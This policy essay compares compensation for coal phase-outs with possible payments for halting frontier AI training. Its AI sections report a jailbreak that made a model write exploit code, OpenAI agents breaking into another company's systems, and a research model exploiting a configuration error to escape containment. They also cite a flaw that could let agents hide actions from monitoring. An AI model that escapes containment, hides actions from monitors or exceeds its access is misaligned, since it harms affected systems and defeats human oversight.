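The Dutch cases only moderately support using notice as a substitute for cash, because the owners had received years of warnings before they invested, as well as ten years of notice. A government that had encouraged an industry to build and then banned it without earlier warnings would have a weaker defence, however much notice it gave.

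The Dutch government paid heavily for restricting coal plants before their notice period ended. From 1 January 2022 it limited each plant's carbon dioxide emissions to 35 per cent of what the plant would emit at full output. It accepted that the operators could not have foreseen this, because the 2019 law had promised them time to earn back their investment. It lifted the limit on 20 June, fearing a gas shortage after Russia invaded Ukraine. For less than six months of restrictions, RWE received €331.8 million and Uniper €165.3 million, including interest. The total is more than nine times what the operator of the Hemweg plant received for a permanent ban.

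These payments were so large partly because of how officials calculated them. Tjepkema and colleagues explain that officials used the electricity prices traders expected in December 2021, when energy was already very expensive. This stopped operators from inflating their losses later, for example by timing maintenance to suit a claim. But it also meant the state paid large sums to companies that were profiting from the energy crisis, and several members of parliament objected.

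RWE allows an unusually direct comparison because it was subject to both countries' laws. It welcomed the phase-out payment in Germany and sued over the lack of one in the Netherlands, so payment probably affected acceptance. There is no sign that it affected compliance, since RWE didn't defy either law. Payment didn't bring an earlier final date either, as the Dutch ban will cover every plant by 2030, eight years before LEAG's last closure in Germany.

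The lawsuits did not visibly weaken the Dutch ban, which stayed in force throughout. In December 2022 a minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that fear of litigation had not held back any policy, though a minister would be unlikely to admit it if it had.

The Dutch government had an easier task, though, because it had five plants to deal with and no coal mines, whereas Germany was closing mines that supported whole regions. Three of the Dutch plants can still burn coal until 2030, and a later government could postpone that date.

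### Paying workers and regions in Spain

Owners can sue over a phase-out, but workers and their neighbours have far more votes. Spain plans to spend about $2.1 billion on its phase-out. Nacke and colleagues list the purposes as renewable energy, unemployment support and regional development, with nothing specifically for closing power plants.

In October 2018, Spain's Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close most of the country's remaining coal mines. The agreement offered older miners early retirement and promised retraining and investment in mining areas. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2024) compares election results before and after the agreement in coal-mining municipalities and in similar places without mines. In the 2019 general election, the Socialists gained ground in the mining areas relative to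 the others.

The study is better evidence about political survival than the German or Dutch cases because it compares places the agreement affected with places it did not. A party that wins votes in mining towns after closing the mines has less reason to reopen them. Payments to owners are unlikely to have the same effect, but the study did not examine places where only owners were paid.

The agreement probably did little to speed up the closures, because European rules already required subsidised, loss-making mines to close by the end of 2018. Voters may have rewarded the government as much for negotiating with the unions as for the money. One election cannot show how long their support would last.

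## How AI companies have responded to unpaid halts

No government is known to have ordered an AI company to stop training. The closest evidence comes from a US government order to the AI company Anthropic, American limits on Nvidia's chip sales to China, and two pauses that OpenAI imposed on itself. Anthropic received its order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026. The order took effect immediately, whereas Dutch coal plants had up to ten years' notice of a ban. By the end of the evening, Anthropic had switched off its two newest models for every customer.

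### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, three days earlier. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code to exploit the flaw.

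The government responded with an export control. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

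Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off Americans too, though the order did not bar them from using the models, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. An order can therefore stop much more than it requires if a company cannot separate forbidden uses from permitted ones. Under a training halt, a company might instead have an incentive to exploit any difficulty in telling training from inference so that it could keep training.

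Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed with it. It objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could discover the same flaws without any jailbreak. It argued that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to everyone. The company said it supported letting the government block unsafe models, but only under a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

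Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted the administration's earlier requests to pull Fable 5 from the market voluntarily. If that is right, the company turned down an unpaid request but obeyed an unpaid order within hours. The comparison is unusually close, although the requests may have differed from the order in ways that mattered. It suggests that legal force was enough without money. It does not show whether money would have been enough without legal force, which is roughly what Denmark and Japan tried.

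The model of a firm's choice between stopping and defiance explains the quick compliance fairly well. Defying the order would have earned Anthropic some extra sales of two AI models, and it could sell its others either way. Wilful violations of American export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, and a service with so many users could hardly have stayed online in secret. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in its most recent funding round, also had a lot to lose beyond the legal penalty. Bove notes that it relied heavily on federal contracts and had filed for a stock market listing, which open hostility with the government could have obstructed.

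### How Anthropic got the order lifted

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and tried to reverse it by negotiation, probably because that looked faster than going to court. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the military's use of its models, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Anthropic was already challenging that label in federal court. On 26 June, two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off.

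Anthropic made concessions to get permission to redeploy its models. It trained a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests and answers. The filter blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming, so the product customers got back was slightly less useful. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

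Anthropic also promised to:

- give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff to help test them;
- notify officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- provide "a significant compute allocation" and dedicated teams for government testing and research;
- work with other companies towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

Some of these promises extended work Anthropic had already been doing with the government for nearly two years, so the order did not cause all of them. Still, Anthropic provided the resources in this settlement. The government offered permission to sell, which cost the treasury nothing and was probably worth more to Anthropic than any plausible compensation for 19 days of lost sales. A government can offer similar permission during a training halt only if it is willing to end the halt.

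Anthropic did not mention a payment from the government, refunds to customers or a figure for lost revenue in either of its statements. Any estimate of lost revenue would be unreliable because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. It would also have to account for customers who switched to Anthropic's older models. For example, if Fable 5 would have brought in $10 million a day and its customers instead spent $7 million a day on the older models, the company would have lost $57 million over 19 days rather than $190 million.

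Customers could lose money too. Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software might face interruptions even if all their staff were American. When the model returned, Anthropic let subscribers use it within their existing plans until 7 July, then extended this to 12 July after some users complained, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. This may have placated customers, but Anthropic bore the cost of the access.

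The order also applied to only one company, while its rivals kept selling. In theory, a firm will demand more compensation if it has to stop alone, yet Anthropic stopped at once, presumably because the penalties outweighed any business it might lose to competitors. OpenAI faced a milder restriction soon afterwards, when the government required a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July.

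### Nvidia and the price of a licence

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost much more under an earlier export control. It had designed a chip called the H20 to comply with previous American limits on sales to China. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that it would need a licence to sell the H20 there too. Nvidia's results for the quarter ending that month included a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It also reported being unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter.

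The charge is a rare published figure for what an unpaid restriction cost an AI company, but it measures only part of the loss. It covers chips and materials that Nvidia could no longer use, a good example of frustrated investment, but not future sales. Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter alone. The company had first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion but reduced it by reusing some materials, so a government that compensated it based on its first estimate would have overpaid.

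Nvidia stopped the shipments but publicly opposed the policy. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called American chip controls a failure and argued that they encouraged Chinese competitors. The company could afford to comply, since it still made a profit of almost $19 billion in the quarter when it took the write-down.

In August 2025 the US government began granting licences for Nvidia to sell its H20 chip in China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent. Nvidia was therefore prepared to pay to have a restriction relaxed, whereas the German utilities had received money for accepting one. This suggests that access to the market was worth far more to the company than the share it gave up. The arrangement also gave the government a financial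 reason to allow the sales, which would be a problem in a halt meant to last.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some training in 2026 without a government order. In July its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety policy. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reports that this voluntary policy committed the company to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

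On 18 August, OpenAI announced a pause that covered only part of its development work. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, but it continued smaller-scale training and evaluations. It had launched Astra by 11 September.

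OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring would use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If experiments needed $100 million of computing, monitoring them would cost roughly another $20 million. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

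OpenAI was the first to accept a delay, without a promise that its rivals would follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with competitors. A firm may therefore accept a short delay alone but want its competitors to join a longer one, as the models of rival firms would predict.

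The second pause was broader. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved, which meant abandoning whatever it had spent on the old run. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

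During the training pause, OpenAI tightened security and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, now without internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That was 11 days after the model escaped and less than a week after OpenAI announced the pause.

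These pauses show that a leading company can stop its most advanced training at short notice and survive commercially. Under the rules it announced in August, OpenAI expects staff to pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is false. Stopping within days is therefore unlikely to be a technical problem, at least for OpenAI. A speed bonus like the one Denmark offered its mink farmers would have much less to pay for, because the farmers had physical work to do.

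The pauses are poor evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a government shutdown order. OpenAI chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to restart, and it benefited from the security work it did in between. A company will pause when it thinks doing so is worthwhile. Under an order, officials would make that judgement, and the company might disagree with them for as long as the halt continued.

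Outsiders also had to rely heavily on OpenAI's own account. In October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. A government that had to depend on similar assurances could not safely make payments conditional on stopping.

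### What a long training halt would add

| Halt | Who decided | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | Use of two models | 19 days for Fable 5 |
| Nvidia H20 | US government | Sales of one chip to China | About four months until the first licences |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | At most 11 days |

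Every company in the table kept most of its business, and none had reason to think the halt would be permanent. Anthropic and Nvidia also needed the government's approval for future sales, which gave them a reason to cooperate unrelated to compensation. Because all the halts were unpaid, they can't show whether money would have reduced the companies' objections.

The Anthropic order cut off income from finished models and left the company free to develop new ones, though the ban on access by foreign employees may have slowed some research. A training halt would instead leave current sales alone and block the future models that investors are paying for, so it might cost a company little in the first month but a great deal by the third year.

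Suppose a company spends $40 billion a year on computing, half of it for training. Leaving the training half idle would waste about $770 million over two weeks and $40 billion over two years. If the company could recover three-quarters of that by using the chips to serve customers, the losses would fall to about $190 million and $10 billion. There is clearly some unmet demand. In September 2026 OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing power. But customers might not take up all the capacity freed by an industry-wide halt, especially at current prices.

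The larger danger is to the companies' finances. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI had raised its projected computing bill by $256 billion in five months and expected to burn through $278 billion in cash. A company with such plans depends on investors who expect better models, and a long halt could make them unwilling to provide more money. Unconditional money could then matter to the company, because it might fail if it obeyed the order.

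A halt of several years would also give companies time to fight it, including time for appeals, lobbying and at least one election. The order imposed on Anthropic ended before a court would normally have decided a challenge to it, and OpenAI had no one to sue over its own pauses. OpenAI has said it will advocate international standards for deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", but it has not yet faced a years-long halt imposed by someone else.

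## What paying for an AI training halt would involve

Proposals to slow or stop frontier AI training cover inspection in far more detail than money. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for an immediate halt, and the letter did not specify who would bear the cost of slowing down. A week later, AI Futures Project published several ways for the United States to slow its own companies without waiting for other countries.

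### Halts that leave companies an income

The simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies use their computing power only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. Another option is to set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that the companies publish, which would leave at most 5 per cent for developing better models.

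In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. At that rate, the minimum shares would come to $28 billion of computing a year for customers, $10 billion for published safety research and $2 billion for new models.

Both options amount to relief in kind, because they let companies replace the banned activity with work that pays. American car makers received similar treatment in 1942, but they had to convert their factories first, whereas AI companies already sell inference. The minimum shares are a milder restriction than a full pause, but they might cost Anthropic more because the $10 billion of safety computing would bring in no revenue. Under a full pause, the company could sell that capacity if it found customers.

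AI Futures Project also suggests letting companies use only older models to help with AI research, or capping the risk that each company may create. It lists subsidies among possible ways to influence companies, but none of its main options includes a payment.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a much stricter halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI wants governments to prevent anyone from building AI far smarter than humans until it can be done safely. The draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold for a "frontier" model in California's law. It would also ban research into better training methods and more efficient chips, potentially for decades.

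None of the draft's fifteen articles requires governments to pay chip owners. The commentary notes that the United States might move chips into monitored sites by using its power to take property for public purposes, which would require compensation. But owners of large data centres could usually keep their chips where they are and go on running existing models. They would have to switch the chips off only if inspectors couldn't confirm how they were being used. This would give owners a strong financial reason to make their data centres easy to inspect, at no cost to the treasury.

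### Three ways to calculate the bill

How much the government would pay depends heavily on how it measures the loss. Anthropic is a useful example because it published its accounts before listing on the stock market in November 2026. Suppose that a halt lasts four years, until the end of 2030, and that half of Anthropic's computing currently goes to training.

Lost market value is the largest measure of what a halt would cost a company. Anthropic reportedly sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026), and much of that value depends on models that don't exist yet. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 15 per cent, or about $10 billion of profit a year. If Anthropic stopped paying $20 billion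 a year for training, its profit would rise to $30 billion. If investors then valued the company at 20 times annual profit, because it could sell only its existing models, it would be worth $600 billion, which is $1.4 trillion less than a $2 trillion valuation.

That figure depends heavily on the valuation date. The same calculation gives a loss of $365 billion if it starts from the $965 billion valuation in The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, which dates from just before the company filed. A formula based on past profit, like the one Denmark used for mink farmers, might give nothing, since the research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 at $1.26 billion. The adjusted margin looks healthier because it leaves out share-based pay and some charitable costs.

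Compensation based on frustrated investment would be smaller. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. About half of this is due before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* (Phillips, 2026). If every chip sat idle, the company would waste about $450 billion. Under a training halt, the half of the computing that serves customers would still cover its cost. If extra sales covered three-quarters of the cost of the other half, the loss would fall to about $56 billion. Anthropic has promised most of this money but not yet spent it, so a careful government would also subtract whatever the company could cancel or pass on to another buyer.

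The smallest bill covers only rent on the chips Anthropic uses now, which comes to $160 billion over four years at $40 billion a year. Under the same assumptions about inference, $20 billion of that, or $5 billion a year, is uncovered.

| Basis | Loss if every chip stood idle ($ billion) | Loss if inference continued ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Commitments due by the end of 2030 | 450 | 56 |
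| Rent on current computing for four years | 160 | 20 |

Inference income offsets seven-eighths of the loss in the two lower rows but less than a third of the loss in market value, because shareholders have paid for growth that existing models can't deliver. After subtracting that income, the largest bill is 70 times the smallest. It covers a single company and is almost seven times what all the world's governments plan to spend on compensation for ending coal power.

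The assumption about extra sales matters a great deal, because every developer would try to sell its spare capacity at once. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of the company's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage. Those sales would continue during a halt, but prices could fall. Anthropic now earns about $68 billion a year. If it doubled its sales by selling the capacity that training had used, and prices fell by 25 per cent, its revenue would rise to $102 billion. The extra $34 billion would more than cover the $20 billion cost of the freed chips. If prices halved, revenue would stay at $68 billion and the freed chips would add nothing to it. The $20 billion total in the table corresponds to a price fall of about 39 per cent. Prices are already under some pressure. Nolan reports that cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's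 revenue between the second and third quarters.

Anthropic could also reduce the loss by returning rented chips. Sacra attributes the fall in Anthropic's third-quarter margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, roughly half the quarter's computing bill. In this example, that is as much as the company spends on training. If Anthropic could let those contracts expire within a few months, a government that paid four years of rent would mostly be paying for chips the company no longer had.

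### Who would receive the money, and for what

A government could attach money to a halt in several ways, and each would reward something different.

| Payment | Recipient | What officials could check | How a recipient could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for verified stopping | Developers | How much computing serves outside customers | Disguise training as customer work |
| Bonus for early compliance | Developers, owners of small chip clusters | When a training run ends or chips reach a monitored site | End a run that was nearly finished, or buy chips to sell to the state |
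| Loans | Data-centre owners | Rental contracts and electricity use | Blame the halt for capacity nobody wanted anyway |
| Safety research contracts | Developers, nonprofits | Published code and results | Present work on better models as safety research |
| Wage support | Research staff | Employment records, interviews | Work secretly for another laboratory |

Paying a developer to stop training influences its decision most directly, but the government has to be able to tell training from inference. AI Futures Project warns that a developer could ask an outside company to generate training data with its model and send the results back, making the work look like ordinary customer use. The developer could also stockpile data during the pause and train on it afterwards, so the payment would help fund preparations for the next race. The government could withhold part of the money until well after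 the halt ended, and reclaim what it had paid if the company had used such data.

Officials might do better to pay for a physical change, replacing the fast cables between a data centre's chips with slow ones. Scher and colleagues explain that, with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Slow cables would therefore restrict training more than inference. Inspectors can check cables more easily than software, so the government could pay once the owner had replaced them. Slow cables would be less reliable against training methods that consist mostly of running a model many times.

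Paying a large developer a bonus for stopping early would achieve very little. OpenAI has shown that it can stop its most advanced training within days, and a company expecting an offer could time the end of a run to collect the bonus. Owners of small chip clusters have more physical work. MIRI's draft gives owners 120 days to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and move it to a monitored site if necessary. The H100 is an AI chip widely used in 2025, when 16 of them cost about $500,000.

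Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy such chips or offer owners cheap electricity at monitored sites. They rate these programmes as very useful for finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips within a country, somewhat useful for clusters of around 1,000, and not useful for the largest data centres, which satellites can see and draw as much power as a small city. This matches the theory that conditional payments help most where enforcement is weak. Buying the chips would also be cheap. A thousand clusters of 100 chips would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices. Governments could cap the price at resale value to stop people from buying chips just to sell them to the state.

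Loans would go to the companies that build and run data centres. *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026) lists Anthropic's main suppliers from its draft prospectus, including Google's cloud business at $111 billion, Amazon's at $110 billion and Microsoft's at $31 billion, as well as the specialist data-centre companies Nscale and Lambda at up to $86 billion together. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have many other customers and businesses. The specialist companies would probably find it much harder to replace one very large tenant, so a loan scheme should concentrate on firms like them.

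A loan to a company that rents out chips gives the developer using them no reason to stop training. But the government could lend only to chip owners who agreed not to rent them out for training and to report any customer who tried it. An owner that helped a developer cheat would then lose its financing. The main danger is that developers would cancel contracts more readily once they knew the government would support their suppliers, leaving taxpayers with the bad debts.

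Under AI Futures Project's minimum shares for safety research, companies pay for the research themselves. The government could buy it instead, at about $10 billion a year for Anthropic. These contracts would keep AI companies busy as war orders did car factories. The project wants companies to publish their code and results, so that auditors don't have to judge whether each experiment improves safety or makes models more capable. If a company used the money to build better models, its competitors could use the discoveries it published.

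Because the research would be published, companies might keep their best methods out of it, which would make it less relevant to frontier models. The project therefore suggests starting with about 5 per cent of computing and raising the share if the research proves useful. These contracts also fit a slowdown better than a full halt. If all computing must serve outside customers, companies have none left for safety research unless the government makes an exception, which developers could exploit. Anthropic has already promised to provide the government with computing for safety tests without asking for payment, so officials might also pay for something they could have had for nothing.

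Wage support could be fairly cheap because few people do this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. Paying all 5,000 a $500,000 salary would cost $2.5 billion a year. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work so they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere. Officials could interview researchers and check where they worked, as MIRI's draft proposes, though secret work for a small group would be hard to detect.

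These researchers may care more about their shares than their wages. Someone with $5 million in Anthropic shares would lose $3.5 million if the company's value fell from $2 trillion to $600 billion. More than 1,000 employees signed the July letter knowing that slower development might cost them money, so some would presumably support a halt without compensation. But signing did not require them to give up a fortune, which would be much harder.

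### Lawsuits, lobbying and nervous lenders

Payment would probably be most effective at preventing lawsuits. Germany required its nuclear operators to drop their cases before collecting any money, and an American government could do the same. A company with a slim chance of winning compensation in ten years might give up its claim for a modest sum now. Anthropic has to publish its accounts, so officials setting the amount could start from figures that weren't prepared for the negotiation.

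Payment would do less to reduce lobbying, because no likely payment comes close to what shareholders could lose. Suppose a halt would cost them $1.4 trillion, and a lobbying campaign could reduce the halt's chance of passing by one percentage point. The campaign would be worth $14 billion to them. If the government promised $20 billion to cover idle chips, the campaign would still be worth $13.8 billion. The government would have to offer hundreds of billions to make much difference.

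Lenders are easier to satisfy because they can't lose more than they lent. If a data-centre company owes $10 billion and a halt leaves it able to repay only $8 billion, a $2 billion guarantee covers the whole loss. Its lenders would have little reason to campaign against the halt.

Developers might need similar help in a long halt, though not at first. Phillips reports that Anthropic expected to have about $200 billion in cash and short-term investments after its listing, enough to cover $5 billion a year of idle chips for decades. Its $450 billion of commitments due before the end of 2030 are a larger problem. If sales stayed flat, four years of current revenue would cover about $160 billion of computing and leave roughly $40 billion of adjusted profit. Together with the cash, that makes $400 billion, so Anthropic would be about $50 billion short. If it couldn't close the gap by renegotiating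 contracts or selling capacity, it might need a government loan to obey the order and survive.

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, makes a more optimistic case. It argues that customers will need years to make full use of current models, so a negotiated slowdown would help every AI company by letting revenue catch up while spending on data centres fell. If that is right, the companies need money much less than they need assurance that their rivals will also stop. But the post also expects a slowdown to cause a stock market correction. A halt could improve the companies' cash flow and still ruin investors who had paid share prices that assumed much faster growth, so those investors would have strong reason to resist it.

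### Whether money can compete with the race

Some developers may want to win the AI race more than they want any sum a government could offer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as a plan built around recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement, and a payment for idle chips would be trivial compared with what it would gain by succeeding.

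Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants any such measures to cover the whole industry. That makes a general order more promising than a payment to one company. If every competitor had to stop too, Anthropic would not risk losing the race, so the government would not need to pay it as much as winning would be worth.

*Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against bargaining with the companies. It says that a plan that fails when a chief executive refuses it "is no plan at all". Even a willing chief executive might be unable to shut the company down. The supplement predicts that if Sam Altman tried to close OpenAI, the company and its investor Microsoft would resist and might replace him. Other developers would continue in any case.

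This is a strong argument against a voluntary buyout, which any developer could refuse, but a weaker one against paying companies that must stop anyway. If the order took effect on a fixed date, whether or not the companies had agreed on compensation, an AI halt could combine offers of payment with the threat of an unpaid ban, as Germany's coal auctions did. However, officials might postpone the date while they negotiated, which would in practice give the companies the veto that the law had denied them.

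A promise of compensation could also make the halt more expensive before it began, by giving companies an incentive to sign more contracts. Anthropic's commitments show how quickly such contracts can add up. Parekh put them at up to $750 billion on 21 October 2026, including deals still under negotiation, and the figure in the prospectus of 2 November was $895 billion. Nobody had promised compensation, and the two totals may not cover the same contracts. But if a government had promised to repay a tenth of all commitments, the difference would have added about $14.5 billion to its bill. Paying only for contracts signed before a date already in the past would remove the incentive to sign more.

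Paying American companies to halt would not stop foreign competitors from catching up. AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted alone, while Scher and colleagues (2025) estimate around six months. As that time ran out, American companies could argue more convincingly that the halt was helping their rivals, and compensation would not rebut that argument. MIRI's draft relies on relief in kind for countries. Those that join may keep making and using AI chips under supervision, while those that stay out lose access to the chips.

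### Bailouts and government shares

Voters who distrust AI companies might support a halt but object to giving those companies public money for it. Continuations notes that opposition to new data centres is one of the few things the American left and right agree on. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports polling that showed growing unease about AI among President Trump's supporters. Paying laid-off staff or small data-centre owners would probably be easier to defend than paying a company worth $2 trillion.

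In 2026 American politicians were already debating whether the public should own part of AI companies. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on large AI companies, payable in shares that would go into a public fund. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* reports that the tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, including data-centre operators and chip makers. Trump then said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, objected that nationalisation would bring companies and government too close together. OpenAI also discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*.

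Under Sanders's plan, owners would give up half their shares without payment, which is the opposite of compensation. The public would also bear part of the loss from a halt. If the government owned half of a $2 trillion company and a halt cut its value to $600 billion, the public fund would lose $700 billion, compared with $70 billion if it held a 5 per cent stake. As a large shareholder, the government might be able to use its votes to stop training without an order, but it would still take this loss.

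Taking shares in return for halt payments might look fairer to taxpayers than giving the money away, although Lichtenberg calls a government stake in companies that lose billions "a bailout in a blazer". Suppose a halted company was worth $600 billion and the government paid it $20 billion in total in return for 3.3 per cent of its shares. If the halt ended and the company's value returned to $2 trillion, the stake would be worth about $67 billion.

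By the same arithmetic, the government would stand to gain $47 billion from ending the halt. Axios makes a similar point about OpenAI's offer, which would give officials a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the company's models. The success of an earlier investment may make that interest harder to resist. The government took 9.9 per cent of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, and the shares had since risen by nearly 400 per cent. A fixed-rate loan would create much less of a conflict, because the government would get back the same amount whether the company resumed training or survived by selling its existing models.
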